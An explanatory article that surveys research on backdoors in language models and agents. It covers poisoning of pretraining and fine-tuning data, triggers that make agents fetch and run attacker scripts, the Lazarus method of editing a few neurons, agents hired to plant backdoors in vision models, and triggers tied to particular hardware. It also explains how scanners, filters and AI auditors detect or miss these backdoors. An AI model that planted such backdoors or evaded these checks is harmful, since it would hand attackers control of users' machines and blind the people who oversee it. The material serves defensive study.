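Earlier experiments had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 0.1% would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. Few people could publish that much text and get it into the dataset, so the largest models would be the safest if attackers needed a fixed percentage. But if 250 documents are enough at every size, collecting more clean text doesn't weaken the attack, and it gives attackers more places to put poisoned documents.

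Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models make up for the dilution by learning from fewer examples. Clean text probably also helps the attacker, because it almost never contains the trigger and so doesn't teach the model a different response to it.

The pattern held for two other behaviours. The researchers continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data for the Llama model from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

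These results don't show that 250 web pages could make a finished frontier model do something harmful. The largest model the team trained was far smaller than today's frontier models, and gibberish is a nuisance that users would notice at once. Anthropic described the hidden behaviours as "low-stakes". The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it before the model had become an assistant, whereas a backdoor that switches off refusals can't be measured until a model has learned to refuse. Their fine-tuned models did produce harmful answers, but in those experiments the attacker controlled part of the fine-tuning data, which is harder to reach than the public web.

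The gibberish and language-switching models also had not been through post-training, the rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a pretrained model into an assistant or agent. In an appendix, Souly and colleagues report that their pretraining backdoors did not survive post-training, although they tested only supervised fine-tuning on fairly small models.

### Which backdoors survive post-training

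In a later experiment, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a more dangerous backdoor that survived the whole training process. They trained three models on 100 billion tokens of web text, up to 0.1% of it poisoned, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer through its command line. The trigger was meant to make the agent download a script from the attacker's server and run it. Because the attacker could rewrite that script at any time, one fixed association in the weights would give them continuing control over the victim's machine.

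The team tried two triggers. The first was a rare string of characters, which the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, such as on a web page. This attack therefore needs both poisoned training data and something like a prompt injection. The second was any file path containing a particular company's name. Such paths occur naturally on that company's computers, so the victim's own request can set off the backdoor.

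The wording of the poisoned documents made a large difference. Some imitated conversations in which an assistant answered the trigger with the command. Others stated the connection as a technical fact, in the style of a forum answer or a software changelog. With the file-path trigger, the largest agent issued the command on 92.7% of test prompts after learning from the factual statements and on 3.2% after learning from the conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that post-training overwrites a conversational habit fairly easily but contains nothing that would correct a false fact the model has learned.

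The table gives the results for the plain statements after all the clean training, with poison at 0.1% of tokens.

| Parameters | File-path trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

A prompt counted as a success if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts. This measure is generous, because a success rate of about 8% per attempt would produce the 92.7% if every attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed. Hu and colleagues defend it by arguing that a deployed agent would meet the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success.

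The attack also used about half a million short documents (0.1% of tokens), far more than a few hundred. The team tried smaller amounts only with the rare-string trigger and the largest model, training one model at each level. The agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts with 2,500 poisoned documents and on 0.8% with 50,000. More poison should not weaken an attack, so the difference is probably noise. The agents never issued the command on the same tasks without the trigger, so the backdoor was real but very weak at these levels.

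In the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues had already fine-tuned Claude models to misbehave in response to a trigger. The standard safety training of the time failed to remove this backdoor, particularly in larger models. Because the researchers inserted it by fine-tuning, their result does not show whether a backdoor learned from web text would last as well.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports the opposite pattern, in which fine-tuning removed more of the poison's effect from larger models. The poison was placed in public online discussions and made models favour one of two named entities. In a model with 65 million parameters, poison at 0.1% of tokens raised the rate at which it preferred the chosen entity from 55.3% to 73.9%, and fine-tuning left about 40% of that increase. In models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters,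 fine-tuning left less than 15% of the increase.

The two experiments differ in too many ways to give a general rule about size. Differences in data, training methods or the type of behaviour could explain the disagreement. Ordinary fine-tuning examples can shift a general preference, but they are unlikely to include a rare trigger and so can't teach the model to ignore it.

### Public text and private training data

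An attacker needs only the lowest level of access, the ability to publish text, to poison pretraining data. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used open dataset. Either 250 or 2,500 poisoned documents would make up a much smaller share.

The attacker has little control over what happens next, however, because the developer may never collect the pages, may filter them out, or may weaken the backdoor with later training. The attacker can check whether the backdoor works by typing the trigger into the released model. If it does, the number of users the attacker can harm depends on the trigger. A trigger based on one company's file paths would mostly expose that company, while a rare string would expose anyone whose agent the attacker can get to read it.

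Developers usually keep their post-training data private, so poisoning it generally requires an insider or a supplier. Souly and colleagues note that developers often buy this data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, though researchers have studied this route less. Poisoning post-training data gives the attacker finer control, because the examples can show exactly how the model should respond in its final conversation format. The model also goes through less subsequent training on clean data that might weaken the effect.

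For agents, text that strangers publish online can reach post-training too, because some developers now fine-tune a cheaper model on recordings of a stronger one browsing live websites.

*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study from November, examines this supply chain for coding agents and discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker's commands run on the victim's machine. A company that downloads a dataset can check the examples for poisoning before training on them, but one that downloads a checkpoint gets the finished weights and usually never sees the data behind them.

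An attacker who can change a checkpoint may not need poisoned data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes a backdoor made by editing fewer than ten neurons.

### Filtering the data before training

A perplexity filter would probably catch the documents that Souly and colleagues used, because each contains hundreds of random tokens in a row. False alarms also do less harm here than in an email system, because nobody has to investigate them. If a filter wrongly removed 1% of the clean text, the developer of the 13-billion-parameter model would lose 2.6 billion of 260 billion tokens, which would probably make little difference.

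The attacker can respond by publishing more. If a filter catches a share T of the poisoned documents, and the attack needs 250 to get through, the attacker has to publish about

250 / (1 − T).

That is 2,500 documents if the filter catches 90%, and 25,000 if it catches 99%. Filtering therefore forces the attacker to plant more documents but doesn't rule out the attack. Filtering is also much harder when the poison is ordinary prose. The plain statements in Hu and colleagues' experiment contained no gibberish or imitation conversations, and those with the file-path trigger contained no rare string either.

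*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes poisoned data that is even harder to recognise. The researchers had a "teacher" model answer about 52,000 general prompts from a public dataset, with a hidden instruction to feel positively about a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and to keep its answers short. They then deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns related to the target, and every answer in which another model detected even slight favour towards it. The remaining data looked like a dataset for teaching concise answers. For example, when asked what an API is, the teacher answered "A software intermediary."

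Models trained on this data still came to favour the target. When asked for their favourite of various things, they named the target far more often than models trained on clean answers did. The effect also carried over from one company's model to another's, which usually doesn't happen in subliminal learning, the earlier technique the attack builds on.

The paper reports that the attack survived 11 defences, one of which was only a control that removed 10% of the examples at random. The other ten included filters that were given the target and the method of attack, and a defence in which another model reworded every answer.

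In the main tests, no filter caught more than 5.8% of the poisoned examples, and the filters also flagged clean data. A basic word-frequency filter caught 4.1% to 5.1% of the poisoned examples and flagged 3.6% of the clean ones. A basic filter that used a language model as a judge caught at most 1.2% of the poisoned examples and flagged 7.8% of the clean ones, so it was less likely to flag a poisoned example than a clean one. This is probably because the researchers had already used a similar judge to remove the most suspicious answers.

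Some of the removed examples suggest what the hidden signal might be. The informed judge rejected a list of party supplies that included "bin liners", a British expression, and the rewording defence changed the phrase to "trash bags". Draganov and colleagues suspect that models learn in pretraining which patterns of wording go with which people and places, and that weaker patterns remain after the obvious ones are removed, but they haven't identified these patterns.

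Rewording helped more than the paper's "marginal reductions" suggests. GPT-4.1 Mini named Reagan in 78% of answers after random removal of examples, and in 24% after rewording. For GPT-4.1 and the United Kingdom, the figures were 50% and 44%. Rewording may be worth doing, but a developer couldn't rely on it to remove the effect.

The attack also needs much more access than publishing a few web pages. In most of the experiments, every example in the dataset was poisoned. When the researchers mixed in clean examples, success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, and 2,000 out of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. Souly and colleagues found the reverse. A likely explanation is that clean data contains nothing to counteract what a model learns about a rare trigger, while every clean answer weakens a general preference. An attacker would therefore have to supply a large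 part of the fine-tuning data, and would probably be the company or person who made the dataset.

Draganov and colleagues also made a backdoored version, with half the examples poisoned, in which mentions of Reagan made models favour Catholicism. It also got past the informed judge and the rewording. Questioning the trained models worked better against the simpler attack, which trained models to favour Reagan. An automated judge concluded that something was wrong in every test of those models, but also in 30% of tests of a clean model. It did substantially worse on the backdoored models, whose preference showed only when a question happened to touch on Reagan.

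Inductive backdoors are another threat to data filters, because the model infers the hidden rule by generalising from examples that each look harmless. The dataset need not contain the behaviour the attacker wants. Draganov and colleagues tested filters on two datasets from earlier work on such attacks. One gave a model the persona of Hitler and the other concerned Israeli dishes. A word-frequency filter caught all of the poison in the first and none in the second. A language model told what to look for caught all of it in both, with almost no false alarms. A real developer wouldn't have that description, so these tests show only that someone who already knows the plan can recognise the examples.

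### Scanning the finished model

A company that downloads an open-weight model usually can't inspect the training data, and testing the model on random prompts is very unlikely to hit a rare trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, February 2026) describes a scanner developed at Microsoft that greatly narrows the search. It uses models' tendency to memorise their training data, and backdoored models memorised the poisoned data especially well.

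The scanner first tries to make the model reproduce some of the poisoned training data. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, repeating this 510 times with different settings for how the model chooses each token. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests, roughly 40% to 95% of these outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and the hidden behaviour.

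Next, the scanner looks for recurring strings. It removes duplicates and standard text, groups similar outputs, and keeps fragments that appear in at least a third of the largest group. Biologists use similar methods to find repeated patterns in DNA.

The scanner then cuts these fragments into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and places each one in front of some ordinary prompts. It gives each candidate x a score,

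L(x) = average over prompts of (γA + δH + ζD),

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights for the three parts. A low score is suspicious.

- A measures attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each token draws on the tokens before it. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens drew mainly on one another, and the tokens of the user's request largely ignored them. A real trigger therefore gives a low A.
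- H is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the model's next tokens. A trigger that forces one fixed answer makes the output very predictable. The scanner adds penalties for candidates that only make the model stop or repeat itself.
- D measures how far the candidate moves the model away from its normal answer.

For D, the scanner records the tokens b₁, …, b_S that the model generates without the candidate. It then calculates

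D = (1 / (S log |V|)) Σ log pₜ(bₜ),

where pₜ(bₜ) is the probability of the same token when the candidate is present, and |V| is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary. If the candidate makes the normal answer very unlikely, D is strongly negative.

Finally, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest scores. For a backdoor with a fixed output, it measures whether a candidate makes the answers to unrelated questions suspiciously similar. For one that produces insecure code, it checks whether the candidate at least doubles the rate of security flaws. If any candidate passes, the scanner classifies the model as backdoored.

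Bullwinkel and colleagues tested it on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The method detected 36 of the 41 that gave a fixed hostile reply and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code, an overall true-positive rate of 87%. In the missed cases, the trigger either was lost among the leaked text or did not make the final ten.

Partial or altered triggers often worked too, so the scanner did not need to recover the whole trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports a similar effect in other backdoored models, where alternative trigger words also produced harmful answers. A tester can therefore expose a backdoor without finding the exact trigger, though only a small set of inputs will work.

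In a test for fixed outputs, the scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. This is encouraging, but with so few models, a scanner with a false-positive rate as high as 21% would still have a 5% chance of raising none. If the rate were 5% and one downloaded checkpoint in a hundred had a backdoor, only about 15% of alarms would point to a real backdoor. Staff could at least investigate each alarm quickly, because the scanner produces a suspected trigger that they can type in.

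### What the scanner may miss

The test models were probably easier to scan than a model poisoned through the web. For the fixed-reply backdoor, half of the roughly 2,600 fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, and the researchers trained each model until it stopped improving. The largest model in the study by Souly and colleagues was trained on 260 billion tokens, which included only 250 poisoned documents. A model could learn a backdoor from so few documents without memorising them well enough to repeat them, but Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test whether this happens.

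Clean training after the poisoning could also make the trigger more precise. In the language-switching experiment, phrases resembling the trigger sometimes set off the backdoor at first, but did so much less often as the model continued to train on clean text. A scanner that relies on such phrases would have less to find. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could get the same result deliberately by training the model to ignore phrases similar to the trigger.

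Some triggers have no fixed wording. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the first idea behind the scanner on a model whose backdoor responded to prompts expressing an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated outputs was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have triggered it. The test used one sampling setting and very short outputs, so the full scanner might have done somewhat better. But a search for recurring strings is poorly suited to a trigger that people can express in many ways.

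The scanner also needs some information about the hidden behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that it assumes no knowledge of what the backdoor does, and this is true of the leaking step. But they weighted the score differently for the two behaviours, and the final check looked for either a repeated answer or insecure code. A model that quietly gave biased advice might need a different check, which someone would have to devise in advance. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one defence among several and says it works best when the trigger produces a fixed response.

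The scanner needs the model's files, so a customer who only sends prompts to a company's server can't run it. Even a defender with full access can't be sure of finding every backdoor.

Other methods detect a backdoor when it becomes active. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity while it runs. In controlled tests on sleeper-agent models, the probes had a more than 99% chance of rating a random case of imminent misbehaviour as more suspicious than a random normal case. Defenders do not need to know the trigger to use a probe, but an attacker who knew about the probe might train the model to evade it.

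An operator can also check an agent's commands before they run. Hu and colleagues consider this the more practical defence against their attack, since a developer can't guarantee clean training data and file paths are too useful to remove from the input. In their attack, the agent had to issue a command to download and run a script, and a rule could block such commands or require a person's approval. Checking commands would work less well against a coding agent that adds a small security flaw to otherwise good code. Hu and colleagues did not test whether poisoned web text could teach a model to do that.

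## A handful of edited neurons: the Lazarus backdoor

Poisoning changes a model's weights indirectly, through training on text the attacker supplies, so the attacker can't be sure of the result. With write access to the checkpoint, an attacker can set the weights directly. Microsoft did this to create the backdoor it announced in November 2026, which edits fewer than ten neurons. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) call the method Lazarus, after the man raised from the dead in the Gospel of John.

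The attacker has to change the saved weights before somebody deploys them, but needs no control over the victim's prompts, agent software or computer. According to *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026), a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system could provide that access. An outsider could also upload an altered copy, which would not look unusual because people who run agents on their own hardware often download a compressed, fine-tuned or merged version of a model instead of the original release. Microsoft has not seen anyone use Lazarus in a real attack.

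### How a neuron stays quiet until the trigger

A language model carries a long list of numbers from layer to layer, and each layer adds something to it. In the gated layers of many current models, every neuron has three sets of weights: gate weights g, signal weights u and output weights d. If h is the list that the neuron reads, the neuron contributes

silu(g·h) × (u·h) × d.

Here the number g·h measures how well h matches the gate's pattern, and silu(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)). When z is strongly negative, silu(z) is close to 0, so the gate is closed and the neuron contributes almost nothing. When z is large and positive, silu(z) is close to z, so the gate is open and the neuron pushes the running list in the direction d, which makes some next tokens more likely and others less.

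Some neurons in the last of these layers hardly affect ordinary answers. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model built for command-line work, has more than 12,000 neurons in that layer. When Zeng and colleagues switched off 128 carefully chosen ones, in Nemotron and in Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, next-token probabilities barely changed, with an average total variation distance of at most about 0.022.

Lazarus rewrites a few of these dormant neurons so that their gates open only after the trigger has appeared. Each neuron makes one token of the attacker's command overwhelmingly likely, and its gate opens only once the earlier tokens of the command are in place, so a seven-token command takes about seven neurons. The rest of the model is unchanged, and its earlier layers do the difficult part, which is processing the text. Zeng and colleagues found that a simple classifier reading h just before the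 last layer could often detect whether a trigger was present, even on new tasks.

The trigger can be ordinary text, such as a date or a company's name. It can appear in the user's request or in something the agent reads while working, such as a program's output.

### How well it worked

The table gives the results for triggers that appeared while the agent was working. Zeng and colleagues used a harmless test command and fitted each edit using either a few or a few thousand recorded agent sessions and other prompts.

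| Model | Edited neurons | Examples used | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% |

Differences in the tests may explain part of the gap between the models. Nemotron's test sessions all used one agent program, while Qwen's included a program that had not been used in developing the edit. The third model, Google's Gemma-4-31B-it, scored 98.7% and 100% with the two kinds of trigger, but these scores came from the same sessions the researchers had used to choose their settings. Qwen scored over 98% on the equivalent sessions but only 83.7% on new ones, so Gemma's figures probably overstate how well the attack would work on new sessions. In longer sessions, the attack worked imperfectly on both Qwen and Gemma.

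For most of these rates, the researchers gave the model a recorded session and the correct earlier tokens of the command, then checked whether it ranked each following token first. A model could pass this test and still make mistakes when writing the command by itself. For Nemotron, the difference was small. When it wrote freely, it produced the whole command in 98.9% of sessions with a trigger in the request and 98.7% of sessions where it encountered a trigger later.

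The main tests found no leakage, meaning the command never appeared without the trigger. In the free-writing test, one of the two Nemotron edits leaked in 0.14% of ordinary sessions, or about 3 of 2,169. At that rate, a company running 1,000 agent sessions a day would average more than one unexplained command a day. If someone read the logs, the backdoor's dwell time could be short.

Different agent programs also expect commands in different formats, and a command in the wrong format does nothing. A single edit of 60 neurons, meant to work across formats, succeeded in 74.8% of Qwen's test sessions with one program and 26.2% with another. It succeeded in 40% with a third program, whose format was not used to make the edit. In 88 of the 96 failures with the second program, Qwen predicted every token of the command correctly but got the surrounding punctuation wrong.

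Ordinary benchmarks would probably not expose the edit. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the clean Qwen model completed 46.6% and both edited versions completed 42.1%. The gap was four tasks out of 88, with one attempt at each, and could easily be due to chance. On two sets of competition mathematics problems, the edited models scored 0 to about 4 percentage points lower.

A closer statistical comparison could do better if the tester knew exactly how the clean model behaves. On ordinary prompts, the Nemotron edit fitted with 2,405 examples changed next-token probabilities by an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.0022. This limits the average total variation distance to about 0.033 per token, so the tester would need at least several hundred tokens to tell the two models apart reliably. But a tester who knows the clean model that well normally has its checkpoint and can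 compare the files instead.

### The traces in the weights

A backdoor that is nearly invisible in a model's answers may still be conspicuous in its weights. The formula for the neuron shows why. The silu function never returns a number larger in size than the one it receives, and the product g·h cannot exceed the length of g times the length of h. The same limit applies to u·h. Therefore

size of the contribution ≤ |g| × |u| × |d| × |h|²,

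where the bars denote length. To force one particular token, a neuron has to outweigh everything else the model has computed about what comes next, so its contribution must be large. For a given h, the product |g| × |u| × |d| must then be large as well. The attacker can make one set of weights smaller only by making another bigger.

Zeng and colleagues turned this and related ideas into five measurements of the last gated layer. They derived three from the mathematics of the attack and took the other two from a language model's output. A simple statistical classifier combined the five into a probability that somebody had edited the checkpoint, without needing a clean copy for comparison.

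To test it, the team assembled 114 edited checkpoints and 103 unedited public ones. They fitted the classifier on 151 of these and kept the other 66 for the test, 35 edited and 31 unedited.

| Trace in the weights | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gate and signal weights point in similar directions | 77.1% | 12.9% |
| Output weights point towards a single token | 77.1% | 9.7% |
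| Output weights are unusually large | 71.4% | 16.1% |
| The product of the three lengths is unusual | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| The three lengths all rank near an extreme of the layer | 85.7% | 32.3% |
| All five combined | 91.4% | 9.7% |

The combined detector caught 32 of the 35 edited checkpoints and wrongly flagged 3 of the 31 clean ones. With so few clean checkpoints, the 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate runs from about 2% to 26%.

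The test was also easier than a real search would be. The edited checkpoints covered three base models and two kinds of trigger, with 19 versions of each combination, and all the versions of a combination altered the same neurons. Most of the edits in the test therefore closely resembled examples used to fit the classifier. A detector trained on edited versions of Nemotron might do worse on an edited model unlike those it was trained on.

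Zeng and colleagues also did not test the detector on other kinds of edit. Their mathematical guarantee covers an attack that uses one neuron per token, and it weakens as the number of edited neurons grows, because many small contributions can add up to a large one. An edit elsewhere in the model might leave the last layer looking normal.

Detectors built for trained backdoors have the opposite limitation. The trigger scanner in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) would probably find little in a Lazarus model, which has no memorised poisoned training data to repeat. For any given text, an edit to the last gated layer also leaves the attention that the scanner measures unchanged, because that attention has already been computed.

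### Two AI auditors

The researchers also asked two frontier models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to inspect all 217 checkpoints. Each audit was a fresh session of up to two hours. The auditor could examine the weights and run the model, but had no clean copy and no information about the attack, the trigger or where to look. It had to label the checkpoint edited, clean or undetermined. The table counts failed audits as undecided.

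| Auditor | Checkpoints | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 | 96 | 5 |

Astra found more of the edits, but it never declared any checkpoint clean. Opus 5.5 recognised most of the clean models but also declared 47 edited ones clean. Astra would be more useful to a company that wants warnings of edits. A company that needs a model declared clean before deploying it could use only Opus 5.5, and that verdict would be weak evidence. If one checkpoint in 1,000 had such an edit, a "clean" verdict from Opus 5.5 would lower the chance of an edit to about one in 2,300.

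In an earlier trial, two sessions with Claude Opus 5 examined an edited Nemotron model and its clean original. The prompt accidentally named one of the edited neurons as an example. The first session found all seven neurons and recovered the marker in the hidden command. The second wrongly reported that the clean model had been tampered with, because it mistook a strong activation that occurs naturally in many language models for an edit. Clean models contain many unusual values, and an auditor without the original for comparison has to decide which ones are signs of tampering.

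### When almost every checkpoint is clean

A false-positive rate of 9.7% sounds moderate. Suppose, though, that a model repository scans 100,000 checkpoints with the combined detector, and that one in 1,000 contains a Lazarus edit. This proportion is invented, since nobody knows the real one. The detector would catch about 91 of the 100 edited checkpoints. It would also flag about 9,690 of the 99,900 clean ones. The share of alarms that are true is

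(0.001 × 0.914) / (0.001 × 0.914 + 0.999 × 0.097) ≈ 0.009,

or about 0.9%. Staff would have to investigate more than a hundred alarms, on average, to find one backdoor, and each false one would cast suspicion on somebody's legitimate work.

Even if the true false-positive rate were 2%, the low end of the confidence interval, only about 4% of alarms would be true. For half of them to be true, the rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. Showing with 95% confidence that a detector has a rate that low would take roughly 3,300 clean checkpoints without a false alarm, and Zeng and colleagues tested 31.

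The AI auditors raised fewer false alarms, so their alarms would be correct more often. At the same proportion of edited checkpoints, about 7% of Astra's alarms and about 3% of Opus 5.5's would be true, though these estimates are based on only one false alarm from Astra and two from Opus 5.5.

An alarm is still useful if it is easy to check. Pogorelec reports that Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers behind Lazarus, says reliable detection requires comparison with the original weights. A repository could run the detector on every file and compare only the flagged ones with their stated base models. The low share of true alarms matters most for checkpoints whose original weights are unavailable.

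### Backdoors for under $30

Editing weights by hand used to take considerable expertise. Researchers had put backdoors into image classifiers this way by 2020, and in 2023 Mithril Security edited a language model to state a falsehood and uploaded it to the model repository Hugging Face. In February 2026, an AI agent, Claude Opus 4.5 working in the coding tool Claude Code, supplied the central idea for Lazarus when it discovered that dormant neurons could be edited and chained together. Microsoft's researchers then spent months formalising and testing the idea.

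By November, agents could carry out the whole attack. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 put backdoors into vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Three of the five target models screened images for unsafe content, and the other two read text in documents. The agents had no internet access and were not allowed to train the models. They also designed the trigger, a faint pattern that changes each pixel value by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255, too little for a person to see.

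The trigger made the screening models pass 93% to 100% of the images they would otherwise have rejected. It made the document readers give the attacker's chosen answer 78% to 100% of the time, with most failures on tall, narrow receipts. Accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed. Each completed edit cost about $10 to $29 in model usage, and the edits to screening models took 1 to 2.5 hours each. Anthropic's safety filters stopped one run, in which Mythos 5.2 was working on a screening model, but the other seven finished.

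These attackers needed the same access as before, the ability to alter a checkpoint that somebody else will run. The attack now takes less skill. Dabholkar and colleagues still had to build a test environment and write detailed instructions, but the agents worked out the edits themselves. For the models that had to produce a fixed sequence of tokens, the agents' designs resembled Lazarus, with one repurposed neuron for each token.

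An agent could also find the edits with read-only access to the weights. Dabholkar and colleagues gave it no clean copy, no sample images and no permission to run the model, and it flagged every edited model and no clean ones. Some of the traces it found were familiar: output weights that pointed towards particular words, such as "Safe", and a few layers with abnormal weights between smooth neighbours. It also found signals passing through channels that a normal model leaves almost unused.

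This is a much better result than Astra and Opus 5.5 achieved on Lazarus, but it covers only seven edited models. An auditor that misses a third of edits would still have about a 6% chance of catching all seven. The edits may also have been easier to detect than Lazarus, which changes only a few neurons in one layer. An image trigger has to pass from the part of the model that processes pictures to the part that writes the answer, so it can leave traces in several places.

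Compressing the model, which users often do to save memory, did not reliably remove the backdoor. When Dabholkar and colleagues stored the weights at lower precision, one edited screening model kept its backdoor. Most of the others lost it, along with much of their ability to handle ordinary images. A user might notice the drop in performance, because the unedited originals kept working after the same compression.

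### A backdoor that appears only on certain hardware

Behavioural tests assume that a model acts the same way in the laboratory as in use. The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026) describes a demonstration by the security firm CertiK in which this assumption failed. CertiK loaded the same weights on two machines and entered the same greeting. The model replied politely on a server with an NVIDIA A100 chip, but on an Apple Mac it called a tool that opened the Calculator app.

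The cause was a difference in how computers handle extremely small numbers. Because precision is limited, some systems round these numbers to zero while others keep them. When CertiK doubled 2⁻¹³⁰, the Mac returned zero and the server returned 2⁻¹²⁹. Such a difference is normally harmless, but CertiK trained a gate in the model whose effect depended on whether a tiny value was rounded to zero, which made the machine running the model part of the trigger.

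A tester who used only the NVIDIA server could not have found this backdoor by trying more prompts, because the full trigger cannot occur there. Testers would need to use the same hardware and software that will run the model, which is difficult for a public repository whose users have many different machines. Inspecting the weights avoids this problem in principle, because the checkpoint is identical everywhere. But the Lazarus detector looks for neurons that force particular tokens, and nobody has shown that it would recognise a gate built around rounding.

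### What limits the damage

The size of an edit is a poor guide to the harm it can do. Editing seven neurons can make a model produce only a short command, but that command can fetch a longer program, as in Hu and colleagues' poisoning attack. The damage then depends on the agent's permissions. Zeng and colleagues point out that OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, two popular open-source agent programs, give the model a command line, network access and the user's credentials by default. An attacker on such a system gets roughly the same access as the user. The same command fails if the agent runs in an isolated environment with no outside connections.

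A screening model cannot run commands, so its backdoor does harm only when a platform acts on its outputs. Anyone who knows the trigger can get prohibited images past every platform that relies on the altered copy, until the platform replaces that copy or adds a second check.

The number of victims depends mainly on how many people run the checkpoint. Removing it from a repository stops new downloads but leaves existing copies in place, where a backdoor with a rare trigger can stay inactive for months. Once the backdoor fires in an agent, the command appears in the agent's records. The operator should keep those records on a separate machine, since a program running with the agent's permissions may be able to delete them.

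## Backdoors proved to be undetectable

A scan can sometimes detect Lazarus because forcing one particular token leaves conspicuous weights. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, in certain kinds of model, a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, even a test that reads every weight. The proof assumes, as modern encryption does, that some mathematical problems take too long to solve.

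In one example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it adjust any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. The company could sell this service to applicants.

### What "undetectable" means

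An honest training algorithm, Train, takes labelled data and returns a classifier h, which outputs +1 or −1. A backdoor consists of two other algorithms, Backdoor and Activate. Backdoor takes the same data and returns a classifier h̃ and a secret key. Activate uses the key to turn an input x into a nearby input x′ for which h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

Goldwasser and colleagues take their definition of undetectability from cryptography. Let Pₙ and Qₙ be two distributions, where n is a security parameter that sets the size of the problem. They are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient algorithm A satisfies

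|Pr[A(Z) = 1 for Z from Pₙ] − Pr[A(Z) = 1 for Z from Qₙ]| ≤ ε(n),

where ε(n) is negligible, meaning that it eventually shrinks faster than 1/n^c for every constant c, as 2⁻ⁿ does. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in n. It may make random choices.

If A outputs 1 to raise an alarm, the left side is the gap between A's true-positive and false-positive rates. Total variation distance limits this gap for every detector, whereas computational indistinguishability limits it only for efficient ones. Two distributions can therefore barely overlap, so that a detector with unlimited time would almost never be wrong, even though every efficient detector does little better than guessing.

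For backdoors, the two distributions are the models that Train returns and the models that Backdoor returns. There are two main versions of the definition, depending on what the tester can see:

- **Black-box undetectability.** The tester can only send inputs and read answers. If Aʰ means that A can query h, then |Pr[Aʰ = 1] − Pr[Aʰ̃ = 1]| ≤ ε(n).
- **White-box undetectability.** The tester receives the complete model, including every weight, so |Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1]| ≤ ε(n).

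### A signature as the trigger

The black-box construction uses digital signatures. The owner of a private key can sign messages, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures. Without the private key, nobody can efficiently forge a signature on a new message, even after seeing many genuine ones. Such schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

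Goldwasser and colleagues treat part of every input as a possible signature. They write the input as (w, y, σ), where w is most of the data, y is a single bit and σ is n bits long. The backdoored model is

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise.

To force an answer, the attacker sets y, signs (w, y) and writes the signature into the last n bits. This changes at most n + 1 bits, which could be the least significant digits of the numbers on a loan application.

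The two models can differ only on inputs with a valid signature. A tester who found such an input without the private key would have forged a signature, so no efficient tester can find even one. This is a much stronger guarantee than a rare trigger phrase gives, because a tester might guess the phrase an attacker would choose.

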